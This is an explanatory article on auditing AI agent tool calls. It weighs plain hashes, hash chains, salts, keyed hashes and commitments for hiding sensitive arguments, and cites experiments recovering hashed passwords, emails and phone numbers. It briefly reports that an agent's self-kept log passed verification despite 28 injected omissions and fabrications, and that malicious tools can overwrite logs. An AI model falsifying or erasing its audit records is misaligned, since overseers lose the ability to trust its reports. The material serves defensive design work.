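# Auditing AI agent actions without keeping sensitive content, and where hashing falls short

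## What an agent's audit log holds and why hashes are put in it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by sending requests to other programs, such as a database, a calendar or a mail server. An audit log is a lasting record of what the agent did, which organizations keep so that others can check its work later. The details that make the log useful to an investigator, such as whose file the agent opened and what it wrote there, are often ones the organization would rather not store in a second place. Many log designs therefore store a hash, a short value computed from the details, instead of the details themselves. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the details were and who reads the log.

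### One tool call and its record

A tool call is an agent's request to an outside program. It consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the structured values the tool needs to act. Many agents make tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting language models to other software. The sample call in its documentation names the tool `get_weather` and passes one argument, the location New York. Each MCP tool publishes a schema of the arguments it expects, and the specification advises client software to log tool use for auditing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

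Suppose that a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to book an appointment. The agent calls a tool named `book_appointment` with four arguments: a patient number, a department, a date and a free-text note for the staff. The clinic's log might then hold this invented record:

```json
{
  "id": "call-0412",
  "time": "2026-11-09T10:14:32Z",
  "requested_by": "receptionist-12",
  "agent": "front-desk-agent 3.1",
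  "tool": "book_appointment",
  "arguments": {
    "patient_number": "00482913",
    "department": "oncology",
    "date": "2026-11-24",
    "note": "Worried about last week's scan. Please ring the daughter, not the home number."
  },
  "authority": "front-desk booking permission",
  "policy_decision": "allow",
  "result": "booked"
}
```

Obot, a company that sells a gateway for MCP traffic, gives a sample record in its guide *What to Log When an Agent Calls a Tool*. The record holds the user, the model, the tool and its arguments, the permissions in force, the policy decision and the outcome. In practice, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

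With a hash in place of the arguments (the digits are again invented), the clinic's record becomes:

```json
{
  "id": "call-0412",
  "time": "2026-11-09T10:14:32Z",
  "requested_by": "receptionist-12",
  "agent": "front-desk-agent 3.1",
  "tool": "book_appointment",
  "arguments_hash": "sha256:5be0...c41a",
  "authority": "front-desk booking permission",
  "policy_decision": "allow",
  "result": "booked"
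}
```

Anyone who opens the log can still see that the agent made a booking for receptionist 12 at 10:14 and had permission to do so, but can no longer see who the patient was.

SafeAI is a software kit that screens what agents take in and send out. Its *Audit Logging* documentation describes a log that stores a hash of the screened content and, by default, never the content itself, and it warns users not to change that setting in production. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of security in open agent systems, argues that hashing parameters and outputs keeps a log auditable while respecting data minimization, the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data that a purpose requires. Yet the survey's own sample record has the file path in plain text beside its hash. Obot's sample record also has both plain text and a hash, but there the hash is meant to prove that nobody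 has changed the arguments, even if the operator later redacts them. The same field can therefore serve two different purposes, and in Obot's design its purpose changes when someone deletes the plain text.

### What a hash function does, and why the order of the fields matters

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, the function used in all of these examples, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The function is public and uses no secret, so the same input gives the same output on every machine. Changing one character of the receptionist's note produces an output that looks unrelated to the first. The function's designers also meant it to be impractical to recover an input from its output, or to find two inputs with the same output. These properties don't prevent enumeration, which means finding an input by hashing possible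 inputs and comparing the results with the known output.

A hash function works on bytes, so two tool calls that mean the same thing can have different hashes. Arguments usually travel as JSON, a text format made of names and values, and the JSON standard (Bray, 2017) defines an object as an unordered collection of such pairs. One program may write the department first and another the patient number, or one may add spaces. An investigator who compared the resulting hashes would wrongly suspect tampering.

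Canonical JSON solves this by giving everyone a single agreed way to write the same data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, removes the white space between elements, sorts property names (including those inside nested objects), keeps lists in their original order and writes every number in one form, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. The clinic's arguments would always be in the order date, department, note, patient number.

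The scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot hold very long integers exactly, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long identifiers as text. It also leaves accented characters unchanged, so two systems that encode the same surname differently will produce different hashes for the same patient. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, avoids JSON for similar reasons and uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for key order and numbers.

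A canonical form makes the hash repeatable. An auditor who holds the original booking can recompute the hash and match it to the log, but so can anyone who guesses the booking correctly.

### Detecting changes and hiding content

The older use of hashes in logs is the hash chain, in which each record holds the hash of the one before. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), a recording system for coding agents, computes each record's hash from the previous record's hash joined to the canonical form of the new event. If someone at the clinic later changed "oncology" to "dermatology" in record 412, the stored hash for 412 would no longer match its contents. Recomputing that hash would break the link to record 413, so they would have to recompute every later hash as well. Hash chains take little time or storage. *Soei*'s prototype checked about 126,000 events per second, and *Securing and Auditing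 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per logged event.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter a record and recompute every later hash in the chain, and the change will go undetected unless an outside party holds a copy of a recent hash. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks hash chains below digital signatures, which let a third party check records without relying on the system that produced them. Neither method reveals an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's own software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

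The hash of the arguments in the clinic's second record is meant to hide the patient's details from log readers, meaning anyone who can see the audit log, whether or not the clinic meant them to see the content behind it. This purpose conflicts with that of a hash chain, which is useful because anyone can recompute its hashes, whereas hiding content with a hash fails to the extent that a log reader can recompute the hash from a guess.

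A log can therefore reveal every alteration without hiding sensitive content. A hash chain built over the clinic's first record, which has the patient number in plain view, would verify correctly and still leave the number readable. Similarly, a vendor's demonstration that its log catches every alteration doesn't show whether the hashed arguments are safe to share. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, separates the two concerns in its control on protecting audit information. The control asks organizations to protect that information from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, but it mentions signed hash functions only as a way to protect integrity.

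Some designs keep the full content out of the log. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, most fields of a record are identifiers, hashes and labels, and a hash points to the full content in a separate store. Access rules on the store can then keep most people from reading the clinic's note, but everyone who reads the log can still see the note's hash.

### What investigators ask of a log

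Suppose that a patient arrives for an oncology appointment that neither the patient nor any doctor requested. Whoever looks into it will want answers to four questions:

- What did the agent do?
- To whom, or to whose data, did it do it?
- On whose authority did it act?
- Is anything missing from the log, and has anyone altered it?

Most of the answer to the first two questions is in the arguments. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query. They call such an action covered but not recoverable, because the log shows that something happened but nobody can reconstruct what. They also prove that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, no number of other records makes compliance with that rule decidable. If the clinic allows oncology bookings only with a referral, an auditor can check that rule from the first version of the record but not from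 the second alone. NIST also calls for audit records to establish the identity of any individuals associated with an event, and the hash removes the patient's identity.

A hashed record is still more useful than one that omits the arguments, because an investigator who has obtained the data elsewhere can check it against the hash. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent emails a document to an outside lawyer. The authorization server, which issues permissions, has a record that a named user approved that recipient and that attachment's hash. The mail gateway computed the hash independently on delivery, and the agent's own log matches both records. The auditor can therefore establish that the email met the policy without reading the attachment. But the recipient's address appears in plain text. If it had also been hashed, the auditor would have needed another way to tell where the document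 went.

Surapani and colleagues ask whose authority an agent's call exercises, for what task and through which chain of delegation. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Hashing the call's arguments does little to hinder this tracing, because the receptionist's identity stays readable. But if a person approved a booking for one patient and the agent made it for another, only the arguments, or comparable hashes of the approved and actual arguments, will show the difference.

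To find missing events, the investigator needs a second record that the agent does not write. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway's record lists four. For the clinic, the appointment system could serve as the second record.

Some guidance calls for logging much more than four arguments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and the agent's reasoning, so that authorized parties can reconstruct what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps the tool name and arguments but omits raw reasoning, partly for privacy reasons.

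### Why keeping the content is risky, and who might read it

Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026 and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 of 102,233 raw records, spread over 16 sessions. Of the matches, 208 were high-confidence, and these contained only five distinct keys, so the larger number mostly reflects weak matches and repetition. Five working keys in a log would still be serious. The sessions came from programmers, so the figures don't show how often medical or other personal data appears, but a log that keeps everything will also keep any such data that passes through a tool call. NIST warns that audit trails can reveal personal information, especially when they record inputs, and tells organizations to limit such information to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment.

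Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target because it may hold the task, retrieved personal data and details of access rights in one place. Its possible readers include a thief who copies it, the clinic's system administrators, and staff at the company that supplied the agent or at the service that stores the log. An outside auditor, a court or a regulator may also receive a copy. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must retain logs and make them available to authorities. According to Zhao, the logging duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Whether a booking agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is for.

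Hashing also helps with erasure requests. European data protection law lets people demand, in many circumstances, that an organization delete their data. Deleting the patient's details from a chained record breaks the chain, but if the chain holds only a hash of them, the clinic can delete the details wherever else it keeps them and the chain still verifies. This satisfies the patient's request only if the remaining hash does not identify the patient.

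These log readers also know different things. An administrator at the clinic can probably look up the list of patients, while someone who stole the log from a storage company probably cannot. The administrator may therefore be able to work out what was hashed, even if the thief learns nothing from the same hash.

### Which parts of the example a reader could guess

A low-entropy value is one drawn from few or predictable possibilities, so someone can guess it. The department is the clearest example, since a clinic has few departments and may well publish the list. The date is also predictable, because appointments fall on working days in the near future and the record's own timestamp shows when the agent made the booking. The patient number can be guessed too, because such numbers have a fixed length, organizations often issue them in sequence, and anyone with the patient register has the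 exact list. Nobody is likely to guess the wording of the note about the scan and the daughter, but a note that read "follow-up", or an empty one, would be as predictable as the department.

How the log groups fields before hashing them also affects how easily they can be guessed. The clinic's record has one hash over all four arguments, so a guess has to get all of them right, and an unusual note happens to protect the other three. A call with no note lacks that protection, but its hash is the same length, and nothing in the log shows which call is easier to guess. A separate hash for each field would let an auditor check the department without learning anything about the note, but a log reader could then identify the department by hashing each name on the short list of departments. Every booking for one patient would also have the same hash in the patient field, so a log reader could follow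 that person through the log without knowing the patient number. SafeAI recommends content hashes for correlating events, which is as useful to someone snooping as it is to an investigator.

Salts, keyed hashes and commitments are meant to address problems like these by bringing random or secret values into the calculation, but the clinic's record, SafeAI's documentation and Obot's sample all use a plain hash. The evidence has to establish which log readers can recover the arguments from such a hash, and how many of the four questions the investigator can still answer from a log once its arguments really are hidden.

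## When a hash hides its input and when it does not

Cryptographers call a hash function one-way if nobody can feasibly work back from the hash of an input picked at random from an enormous set to any input that produces it. The arguments of a tool call are seldom chosen that way, so whether a plain hash hides them depends on how well someone reading the log can guess them.

### One-wayness assumes an unpredictable input

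Rogaway and Shrimpton, in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (2004), define one-wayness through a game. A referee picks a message uniformly at random from all strings of a given length, hashes it and gives the output to an adversary, who also knows the function. The adversary wins by finding any message that hashes to that output. The function is one-way if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning.

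The guarantee depends on the referee's random choice. If the referee picked one of a clinic's twelve departments instead, an adversary with the list of departments would win every time, against any hash function. Rogaway and Shrimpton exclude the case in which both the function and the output are fixed beforehand, because a program could then have the answer written into it. Someone with a short, complete list of the possible inputs has almost the same advantage.

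The Australian Bureau of Statistics promised to hash people's names from its 2016 census in a way that was "not reversible", and asked the University of Melbourne for advice. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2018), in *Options for encoding names for data linking*, replied that the claim was mathematically incorrect for names. Australians use fewer than 400,000 surnames, and at a seminar at the bureau the three researchers recovered a volunteer's name from its SHA-256 hash in a few seconds. They wrote that, by modern standards, a hash hides its input only if there are at least 2^128 possible inputs. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017), a critique of a related scheme at the UK's statistics office, sets the minimum at 2^112 and adds that all inputs must be equally likely.

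The bureau could not have made the promise true with a better function, because it wanted to match names in new datasets against its coded names. Matching requires a procedure for checking whether a name fits a code, and anyone who can run that procedure on one name can run it on every name in the directory. Culnane and colleagues point out that this is true of hashes, encryption, keyed hashes and even random codes with a lookup table. The same holds for an audit log, so a designer who wants an auditor, but not a snoop, to be able to match content against the log has to give the auditor something the snoop lacks.

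### How many guesses it takes

Suppose a field has N possible values, all equally likely, and a log reader has the list. The reader can hash each value in turn and compare the result with the logged hash, which finds the right value in at most N trials. The right value is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the average is (N + 1) / 2 trials. Using a stronger hash function, or one with an output twice as long, changes neither number. A strong function even helps the guesser in one way, because two different inputs almost never share an output, so a match almost certainly identifies the input.

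Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the best-known example in *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* (2012). A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are only one billion possibilities to try. Felten wrote that a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to fetch a coffee, and in 2024 FTC staff put the time at seconds. The hashed taxi numbers in a New York City data release had the same weakness. Felten concluded that hashing leaves a field exposed unless it is far harder to guess than a Social Security number. He also warned that a guesser may already know things about the person that narrow the possibilities.

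Real values are rarely all equally likely. Min-entropy measures how unpredictable a value is, based only on its most likely possibility. If that possibility has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits. For N equally likely values, this is log₂ N, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a random nine-digit number has just under 30. NIST uses min-entropy in its standards for random number generators.

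Suppose a field has 1,000 possible values, one of which appears in half of all records while the other 999 share the rest evenly. Its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because the first guess is right half the time, whereas 1,000 equally likely values would give about 10 bits. The average number of guesses is 251, which greatly overstates the protection for records that hold the common value. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) shows how badly that average can mislead, using a leaked set of 32 million passwords from a gaming site. More than twenty users seemed to have chosen long random strings, and they alone push the average above 2^106 guesses, even though the common passwords in the set are still easy to guess.

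Bonneau instead measures what share of the values an attacker would find with a limited number of guesses at each, because a real attacker with many targets gives up on the hard ones. Most audit logs also hold many records, so a designer who reports that the typical argument is hard to guess tells readers little about how well hashing protects patients whose records hold the most common values.

### Equal inputs give equal hashes

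A plain hash leaks something even when nobody can guess the input. Because equal inputs have equal hashes, a log reader can see which records share a value and count how often each value occurs. Canetti observes in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997) that every deterministic function f leaks in this way, because f(x) is itself information about x.

Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, distinguish linking records within one dataset from linking them across several. Within a dataset, all the records about one person are linked even if the name is missing, and together they may be enough to identify that person. Two organizations that hash the same email address in the same way get the same result and can use it to join their datasets. If a clinic and a pharmacy both logged plain hashes of a shared patient number, anyone with both logs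 could match a patient's records. FTC staff likewise object that hashed identifiers in general still work as lasting signatures for a person or a device.

Counting can also reveal what a hash stands for. Smith is by far the most common surname in Australia, so the most frequent hash in a list of hashed surnames is almost certainly Smith's, and anyone can work this out without hashing any names. Culnane and colleagues tested whether shortening the hashes, so that many names shared each one, would help. They tried 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups, and Smith was in the largest group every time.

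A hash can link records even when its input is too random to guess. The hash of a patient identifier made of 256 random bits would link that patient's records as reliably as the hash of a three-digit identifier.

### Salts and slow hashes

Password systems have dealt with guessable inputs for decades. Their standard remedy is a salt, a random value, different for each user, that the system hashes together with the password. The system usually stores the salt unencrypted beside the hash, because it needs the salt to repeat the calculation whenever the user logs in.

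A salt makes precomputed tables of hashes useless. Reardon and colleagues built such a table for all ten billion possible North American phone numbers, and anyone who has it can look up an unsalted hash at once. If every record has a fresh salt, an attacker would need a new table for each record, which saves no work over guessing from scratch. Salts also stop anyone reading the log, including investigators, from linking or counting records by comparing hashes, since two records with the same patient number have different hashes.

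A visible salt does not protect a single record from guessing, because a reader can hash each guess together with the salt and still needs at most N trials. Felten had written in a post that a salt gives a strong guarantee if it stays secret. In the comments, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected that a salt is by definition in the clear, and that a salted Social Security number takes about 2^30 trials, which is a small effort. Felten agreed that "salt" had been the wrong word and that a well-made secret protects the number. A vendor that describes its log's hashes as salted has therefore omitted the important fact of whether log readers can see the salt.

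Canetti shows that no hash open to public checking can prevent guessing. With such a hash, a newspaper could print a puzzle with a short string beside it, so that readers who have solved the puzzle can confirm their answer while the others learn nothing. A one-way function is not enough for this, because it might still reveal half of the answer. Canetti therefore defines a randomized hash from which a reader can learn only by trying out answers, and one of the suggested constructions is in effect a salted hash. Readers must still be able to try answers in order to check their own, so if the solution is a 0 or a 1, anyone can find it within two attempts. The guarantee is useful only when no single answer is too likely.

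Slow hashes make each guess take longer. The designer repeats the hash thousands or millions of times, or chooses a function such as Argon2, which is designed to be expensive to run on specialized hardware. A millionfold slowdown adds about 20 bits of work, so searching all Social Security numbers would take as much work as searching about 2^50 values with a fast hash. But if the input is one of only twelve department names, an attacker still needs at most twelve guesses.

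A slow hash takes an honest user as long to compute as it takes an attacker. *Soei*'s prototype checks 126,000 events in a second. If each event also carried a hash that took a tenth of a second to compute, recomputing those hashes one after another would take three and a half hours. Reardon and colleagues add that slow hashing only delays an attacker, which suits passwords because users can change them after a theft. A delay is less useful for a diagnosis or a date of birth, which a patient can't change.

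### Keyed hashes

A keyed hash, usually HMAC, takes a secret key as well as the data. A log reader without the key cannot hash a guess and compare the result with the log. *PEEPLL* (2019), which describes a scheme for disguising identities in event records, explains that the key enlarges the input, so a guesser has to get both the key and the value right.

An attacker who knows the device address behind one hash cannot feasibly try every possible value of a 256-bit secret that was hashed with it. *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020) calculates that this search would take a million graphics cards more than 10^53 years.

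HMAC protects guessable inputs only while its key stays secret. Culnane and colleagues criticize several papers for rejecting encryption because a key holder can decrypt the data, then recommending HMAC, which a key holder can undo by guessing when there are few possible inputs. If the key leaks, every record made with it becomes as weak as a plain hash, including records in copies that left the operator's control years ago, which the operator cannot repair with a new key. One precaution they suggest is to split the key among several people so that nobody can use it alone, but a logging system that hashes every tool call needs constant access to the whole key.

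Equal inputs also produce equal hashes under the same key. Bonneau relied on this in a study of almost 70 million Yahoo users. The collection system hashed each password with a secret key, and the key was gone before the analysis began. Nobody could then test a guess, but the hashes still showed exactly how many users shared each password. In an audit log, the same property lets both investigators and snoops trace a patient across records. A reader who knows what one record contained can recognize that value wherever it recurs. The operator could change the key every month to limit both the tracing and the damage from a leak to that month, but investigators would then be unable to follow a patient from one month to the next.

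An outside auditor needs the key to check even one record independently, but that key also lets the auditor test guesses about all the others.

### Commitments

A commitment avoids that difficulty by giving every record its own secret. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (1996), compare it to a locked box. The sender locks a message in the box, gives the box to the receiver, and hands over the key later. The box must be hiding, so that the receiver learns nothing useful about the message while it is shut, and binding, so that the sender can't change the message after handing it over. They trace the idea to Blum's method for tossing a coin over the telephone, where one party must fix a choice before hearing the other's call.

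A plain hash is binding, because nobody can find a second message with the same hash. But Halevi and Micali list it as a "false solution", since the receiver can rule out candidate messages by hashing them. Systems commonly hash the message together with a long secret random string, which is much better, but Halevi and Micali do not accept this as proven. A hash function can leak some bits of its input even if nobody can find collisions, so proving that it hides the message requires a further assumption about the function.

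Their own scheme needs no such assumption, and its simplest case shows how to hide a single yes or no. Suppose that the clinic wants to commit to whether a patient gave consent, using a hash with a 128-bit output:

1. The clinic generates 518 random bits and keeps them out of the log.
2. It picks a random set of positions in that string and counts the ones there. If the count is odd, it flips the answer from yes to no or from no to yes. If the count is even, it leaves the answer alone.
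3. It logs the hash of the random string, the chosen positions and the answer as it now stands.

A log reader can't tell whether the clinic flipped the answer. The random string is far longer than its hash, so very many strings share that hash, and close to half of them give an odd count. Even with unlimited computing power, the reader could do almost no better than guess. To open the commitment, the clinic gives an auditor the random string. The auditor checks it against the hash, repeats the count and undoes the flip if there was one. To lie, the clinic would need a second string with the same hash and the opposite count, but the hash function is designed to make finding two strings with the same hash infeasible. If the clinic makes a fresh random string for every record, two patients who both said yes will have unrelated commitments.

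No scheme can be both hiding and binding if both sides have unlimited computing power, so designers must choose which property depends on a computational assumption. Naor's *Bit commitment using pseudorandomness* (1991) makes hiding depend on one, whereas Halevi and Micali make binding depend on one. Halevi and Micali's choice has an advantage for a log that an organization will keep for decades, because the old answers stay hidden even if somebody breaks the hash function in twenty years. After such a break, the clinic could open its old records falsely, which is a reason to have outside parties check important ones early.

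Unlike a plain hash, a commitment can't be checked against the original booking alone. The auditor also needs the random value, called the opening, so somebody has to keep it. If the clinic loses it, nobody can prove what the record held or refute a false account of it. An operator who wants to avoid an investigation has a motive to lose openings, so an investigator would want a second party to hold copies. However, deliberately destroying openings is legitimate when it is done to answer an erasure request. Once every copy of the data and its opening is gone, a commitment of Halevi and Micali's kind reveals practically nothing about the patient.

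### The case for a plain hash

Despite these weaknesses, a plain hash has advantages. It needs no key or opening that could be stolen or lost, and a patient's lawyer can check a document against the log as easily as the clinic can, using public software and without asking permission. FTC staff, who openly criticize companies that call hashed identifiers anonymous, acknowledge that secure hash functions have valid uses in security.

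A plain hash also hides some kinds of content very well, such as the access keys found in the logs of coding agents. Software normally generates these keys at random, so no list of likely ones exists. A long, original report is just as safe from a reader who has never seen it. But a reader who has a copy can confirm that the agent handled that document, which might matter a great deal if the document was leaked.

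A long input can still be easy to guess. Reardon and colleagues recovered 42% of some six million hashed email addresses by comparing them with addresses already public, even though email addresses vary in length and allow many combinations. A four-page consent form on which only the patient's name changes is no harder to guess than the name.

Plain hashes also prevent casual reading. An administrator who opens the log to find out why a server crashed won't learn about anyone's oncology appointment without deliberately trying to. The privacy scholar Peter Swire made a related argument in a comment on Felten's post, about companies where many employees see a hashed Social Security number but don't know the secret that went into it. Felten answered that employees who shouldn't see the number should see nothing in its place, because the hash is of no use to them. That is a fair reply for a call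 center screen, but it is weaker for an audit log, where somebody may later need the hash to check a disputed record.

### One hash per field or one for the whole record

Hashing several fields together makes them harder to guess than hashing each one separately. If three unrelated fields have 1,000 equally likely values each, a single hash over all of them has a billion possible inputs (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), while separate hashes take at most 3,000 guesses in total to reverse (1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000). A billion is still too few to protect the input, since it is also the number of possible Social Security numbers. Real records have fewer likely combinations because their fields are related. Culnane and colleagues note that first names go in and out of fashion, so a birth date narrows down the name. A log reader who already knows two of the three fields needs at most 1,000 guesses to find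 the third.

Hashing several fields together protects better against linking and counting. Few records match in every field, so few hashes repeat. The UK's statistics office built eleven coded identifiers for each person from different combinations of name, birth date, postcode and gender, and reported that at least 98% of each identifier's values were unique. Culnane and colleagues recommend a version of this with a keyed hash. A reader without the key has few repeated hashes to exploit, and someone who steals the key still has to guess every field in a combination at once.

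However, a whole-record hash only lets an auditor check the record as a whole. One wrong letter in the surname makes the check fail without showing which field is wrong, which is why the British office used eleven combinations of fields instead of one. Nobody can prove which department the record names without also revealing the patient number and the note. If the designer adds separate plain hashes to allow partial checks, the log holds both kinds, and a reader can start by guessing the inputs to the easier ones.

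Committing to each field separately resolves the conflict. If each field has its own secret random value, the clinic can open the department's commitment for an auditor while the patient number stays as well hidden as before. The clinic must then keep four openings for each booking instead of one, but the log need not grow as fast, because a Merkle tree can combine the salted hashes of many fields into a single value.

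## Experiments on recovering hashed passwords and email addresses

Guessable inputs were a problem for password systems decades before tool-call logging existed, and today's remedies were developed in response to attacks on real users' passwords. Researchers have since run similar experiments on hashed email addresses and phone numbers. Both are common arguments in tool calls, so these experiments come closest to measuring how well hashing hides an argument.

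### What passwords taught system designers

Unix at first kept every user's actual password in one file and relied on access rules to protect it. Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, explain why Unix's designers gave this up. They describe an accident on a shared computer at MIT in the early 1960s. While one administrator was editing the password file and another the daily message to users, a software fault swapped the two files, and for a time everyone who logged in got a printout of all the passwords. Even without such a fault, privileged users could copy the file, and anyone with access to the backup tapes could read it. A log that keeps arguments in readable form has the same weakness, because every backup is another copy to protect.

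Unix began running each password through a function that was hard to reverse and storing only the result. When someone logged in, the system ran the function on what they typed and compared the two results. The designers wanted this to be safe even if everyone could read both the password file and the program.

The hash function resisted attack well, but most of the passwords were easy to guess. Morris and Thompson collected 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely. Of these, 2,831 (86%) were either simple strings of at most six characters or entries in dictionaries and lists of names. A five-minute dictionary search found about a third of the passwords. Testing a guess against the whole file took hardly longer than testing it against one entry, so an attacker with a large collection of stolen password hashes had many more chances of a match for nearly the same work.

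One computer center tried to solve this by assigning passwords itself. Each had eight characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits, and trying every such string would have taken 112 years on a computer of the day. However, the program that generated the passwords had only 32,768 possible starting values, so it could produce only that many passwords. A friendly user generated them all in about a minute. Patient numbers and account numbers can fail in the same way if the issuing system uses far fewer values than the format allows.

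Morris and Thompson report that the designers of Unix switched to a much slower hash function, had the system prompt people to choose longer passwords, and added a salt. The salt had only 12 bits, but it multiplied the work of testing one guess against a large collection of hashed passwords by 4,096. It also hid whether a person used the same password on two systems, which the designers welcomed.

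They considered it more important that salts defeated precomputed tables, which could crack a new password within milliseconds. These tables took up a great deal of storage until 1980, when Martin Hellman published a method that keeps only a fraction of the results and recalculates the rest when needed. Reardon and colleagues recount that Philippe Oechslin later refined this method into rainbow tables. One person could now do the slow computation and share a table of manageable size, which made unsalted hashes much more dangerous to store.

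NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now requires salts and slow hashes for passwords. The detailed rules, in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, require a salt of at least 32 bits and a hashing scheme that deliberately uses a lot of computation. The amount of computation should be as high as the system can handle and should rise as computers get faster. The rules also recommend a further step that uses a secret key, which the operator should keep apart from the hashes, preferably in protected hardware. NIST considers guessing impractical as long as the key stays secret.

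An audit log that used all of these measures would still lack one protection that password systems have. NIST requires those systems to reject any password on a list of common or leaked ones, so the most easily guessed passwords are never hashed. An audit log can't exclude common values this way, because a clinic, for example, can't refuse a booking just because it is for a popular department.

### Six million hashed email addresses

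Data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell consumer data, often hash email addresses with none of these precautions and then call them anonymous. Reardon and colleagues tested this claim on samples from brokers. Shortly after the project began, the FTC sued the broker Kochava over location data, and many brokers started to demand contracts before releasing a sample. Four brokers provided samples without a contract. The samples contained 6,040,775 rows that paired hashed email addresses with the identifiers advertisers use to recognize a phone, and two samples also included GPS coordinates and internet addresses. Brokers that don't require a contract may not be typical, although nearly all the others the researchers found advertised the same types of data.

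The researchers then tried to recover the addresses from several kinds of guesses:

| Where the guesses came from | Hashes tested | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 billion addresses from six data breaches | All 6 million | 42% |
| 5.7 billion addresses from all breaches known to one website | 1.1 million, from three brokers | 88% |
| Password-cracking methods | All 6 million | Over 97% |
| Made-up addresses | Samples of 1,000 from each of three brokers | Over 50% |

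The first two tests measure how often an address has already leaked. They require only a list of addresses, not a theory of how people invent them. Reardon and colleagues compiled theirs in an hour or two of searching the web and estimated that it covered 30% to 40% of all email addresses. The share they recovered was close to that estimate and fairly steady across the brokers, from 41% to 54%.

The longer list belongs to Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether a breach has exposed their email address. The article's abstract applies the 88% to all the hashes, but Hunt could test only three of the four samples because his site stores a different type of hash from the one used in the fourth. The fourth sample was by far the largest and had the lowest match rate in the first test, 41% against 48% for the other three combined, so the result for all six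 million hashes might have been somewhat below 88%.

Reardon and colleagues expected the matches to grow in proportion to the list, but on the three samples that Hunt tested, a list about three and a half times as long produced nearly twice as many. Only one in eight addresses remained unmatched, even though sellers describe the data as anonymous. Those addresses presumably seldom appear in breaches, for example because they are new or because people use them for few accounts.

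Specialists in password cracking, who had offered to try their own methods on the hashes, produced the highest recovery figure within days. Their result shows how much skilled people can recover when they use any method that works. It is weaker evidence of why they succeed, because the article does not separate addresses found on existing lists from those built by guessing.

The test with made-up addresses fills part of that gap. The researchers used a program to combine names, words and numbers into plausible addresses at popular email providers, so it could recover an address that had never leaked. This isolates how predictable people are when they pick an address. It is also the weakest of the tests. The samples were small, and the researchers left out one broker, whose data had arrived late, because a repeat seemed pointless after the 97% result. They had also studied leaked addresses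 to choose which patterns to try, so someone who had never seen such a collection might recover fewer, though anyone who uses email knows roughly what addresses look like.

The researchers emailed a random sample of the recovered addresses, and 369 people completed a survey about the sale of their data. Of the 353 who answered a question about consent, three remembered giving it. The recovered addresses included 457 at the US Army and five at the National Security Agency, whose owners probably have more reason than most to object to being included in marketing data.

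Finding the email address or person behind a hash sometimes takes little or no guessing. One broker advertised 650 million email addresses together with names, birth dates and three ready-made hashes of each address, so a buyer with a hashed address could look up the original. The public service Gravatar supplies profile pictures to websites that send it the hash of a user's email address, and a profile may also give the person's full name and phone number. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster included a hash in its privacy policy to show what an anonymized address looks like. Reardon and colleagues recovered the address on their first guess because it was an obvious placeholder.

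### Hashed phone numbers in messaging apps

A phone number is easier to recover from its hash than an email address because official numbering plans limit the possible numbers. Messaging apps process many phone numbers during contact discovery, when they check which people in a user's address book already use the service. Some apps send the service hashes of the numbers so that its operator can't read the address book. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *All the Numbers are US* (2021), measured how well this protects the numbers from the operator, an intruder on its servers, or an agency that forces it to hand over data.

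They first counted the possible inputs. International rules allow about 52 trillion phone numbers, of which 758 billion are for mobile phones. They removed the mobile numbers that standard phone software or WhatsApp would reject as invalid, which left 118 billion. An earlier study had used an upper limit of 811 trillion, so better knowledge of the format alone shrank the search by a factor of nearly 7,000.

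Hagen and colleagues then compared three ways of recovering a phone number from its hash. Looking it up in a complete table of numbers and their hashes took a tenth of a millisecond, but the table needed several terabytes of memory, and less than 7% of it fitted on their machine. Hashing every number from scratch needed no table and took a little over 15 hours. A compressed table designed around the structure of phone numbers took a day to build and filled only 24 gigabytes. With it, they recovered more than 99.99% of the numbers, at about 20 per second.

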